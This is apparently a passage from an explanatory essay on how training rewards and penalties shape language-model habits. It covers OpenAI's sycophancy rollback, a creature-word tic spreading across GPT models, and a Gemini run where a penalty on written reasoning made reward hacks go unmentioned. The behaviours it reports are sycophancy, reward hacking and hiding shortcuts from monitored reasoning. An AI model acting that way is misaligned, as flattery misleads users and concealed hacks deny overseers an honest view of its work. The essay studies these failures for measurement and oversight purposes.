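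A small change in weights can have this effect. Suppose the main reward scores a flattering answer 0.2 below a candid one, and the user-feedback reward scores it 0.5 above. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the flattering answer's combined score is 0.06 lower. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, it is 0.01 higher, and training starts to favor flattery wherever this comparison holds.

Before the release, OpenAI ran its standard evaluations and tested the model with a small number of users, tracking their ratings, preferences and usage. The results looked good. But user ratings were also part of the new reward, so higher approval could mean a better model or a more flattering one. OpenAI had no pre-release evaluation for sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company released it because the users in the test liked it.

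OpenAI changed the system prompt that Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. It then started adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process and committed to blocking releases over behavior problems, even when user tests look good. These are checks on a finished model, and OpenAI didn't announce a target for how often a model should agree with users during training.

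OpenAI's account supports measuring how often a model is sycophantic, because the existing aggregate measures missed the sycophancy. The account can't establish how much the thumbs-up reward contributed, because OpenAI combined it with other changes and published no comparison that isolates its effect.

### A habit that outlived its reward

After users complained that GPT-5.1 was too familiar, OpenAI looked for verbal tics in the model's responses, and a safety researcher asked the company to include "goblin" and "gremlin" in the search. OpenAI found that both words had become more common, but did not consider the level alarming. It found the connection between these words and ChatGPT's Nerdy personality only after a larger increase with GPT-5.4.

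The company then compared training outputs that contained the creature words with outputs for the same tasks that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets the company checked, the reward for the Nerdy personality tended to be higher for outputs with these words. This reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without that prompt.

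A parity check on the ratio of mentions between personalities would have missed this spread, because the ratio stays the same if mentions double both with and without the Nerdy prompt. The Nerdy personality produced two-thirds of all mentions in ChatGPT, so such a doubling would add about one mention elsewhere for every two it added there.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. Although it launched without the personality, it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. Its supervised training data contained many examples of both words. OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which a reward makes a habit more common, the model's outputs become training data, and the data reinforces the habit. OpenAI also added an instruction for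 Codex, its coding agent, to suppress mentions of the creatures.

Zhao and colleagues tested a persona-preserving penalty meant to limit this kind of spread within a training run. The penalty would not stop a habit from reaching the next model if that model is trained on the earlier one's outputs, so a developer would also have to check how often the habit appears in the training data.

The count also depends on which words it includes. OpenAI later identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as part of the same habit, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate. A cap on goblins and gremlins would not have limited the other four, and a cap on all creatures would have discouraged legitimate mentions of frogs.

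### Shortcuts that the model stopped mentioning

The small training run described earlier from Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon is the clearest case in these developers' reports of a measured rate falling while the behavior became less visible, though the run was not part of any production model. A penalty meant to discourage shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Hacking-related words fell by 61%, while the share of hacks that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If total hacking rose by the same 26% as hack-like solution features, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4/11.2 ≈ 4.1).

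Unlike most such accounts, this one has a comparison run. In the excerpt Cheng reproduces, Google reports that mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run after it removed the visibility of the model's reasoning. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model mention hacking less. It doesn't establish that the penalty caused the increase in hacking, which might have happened anyway as the model learned which shortcuts earned reward.

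The penalty scored outputs one at a time, so the run did not test an aggregate constraint. A cap on how often the model mentions shortcuts could still create the same incentive, because training usually enforces a cap by penalizing each output that counts toward it. The cap would stop penalizing the model once mentions were rare enough, whether the model had stopped taking shortcuts or only stopped writing about them.
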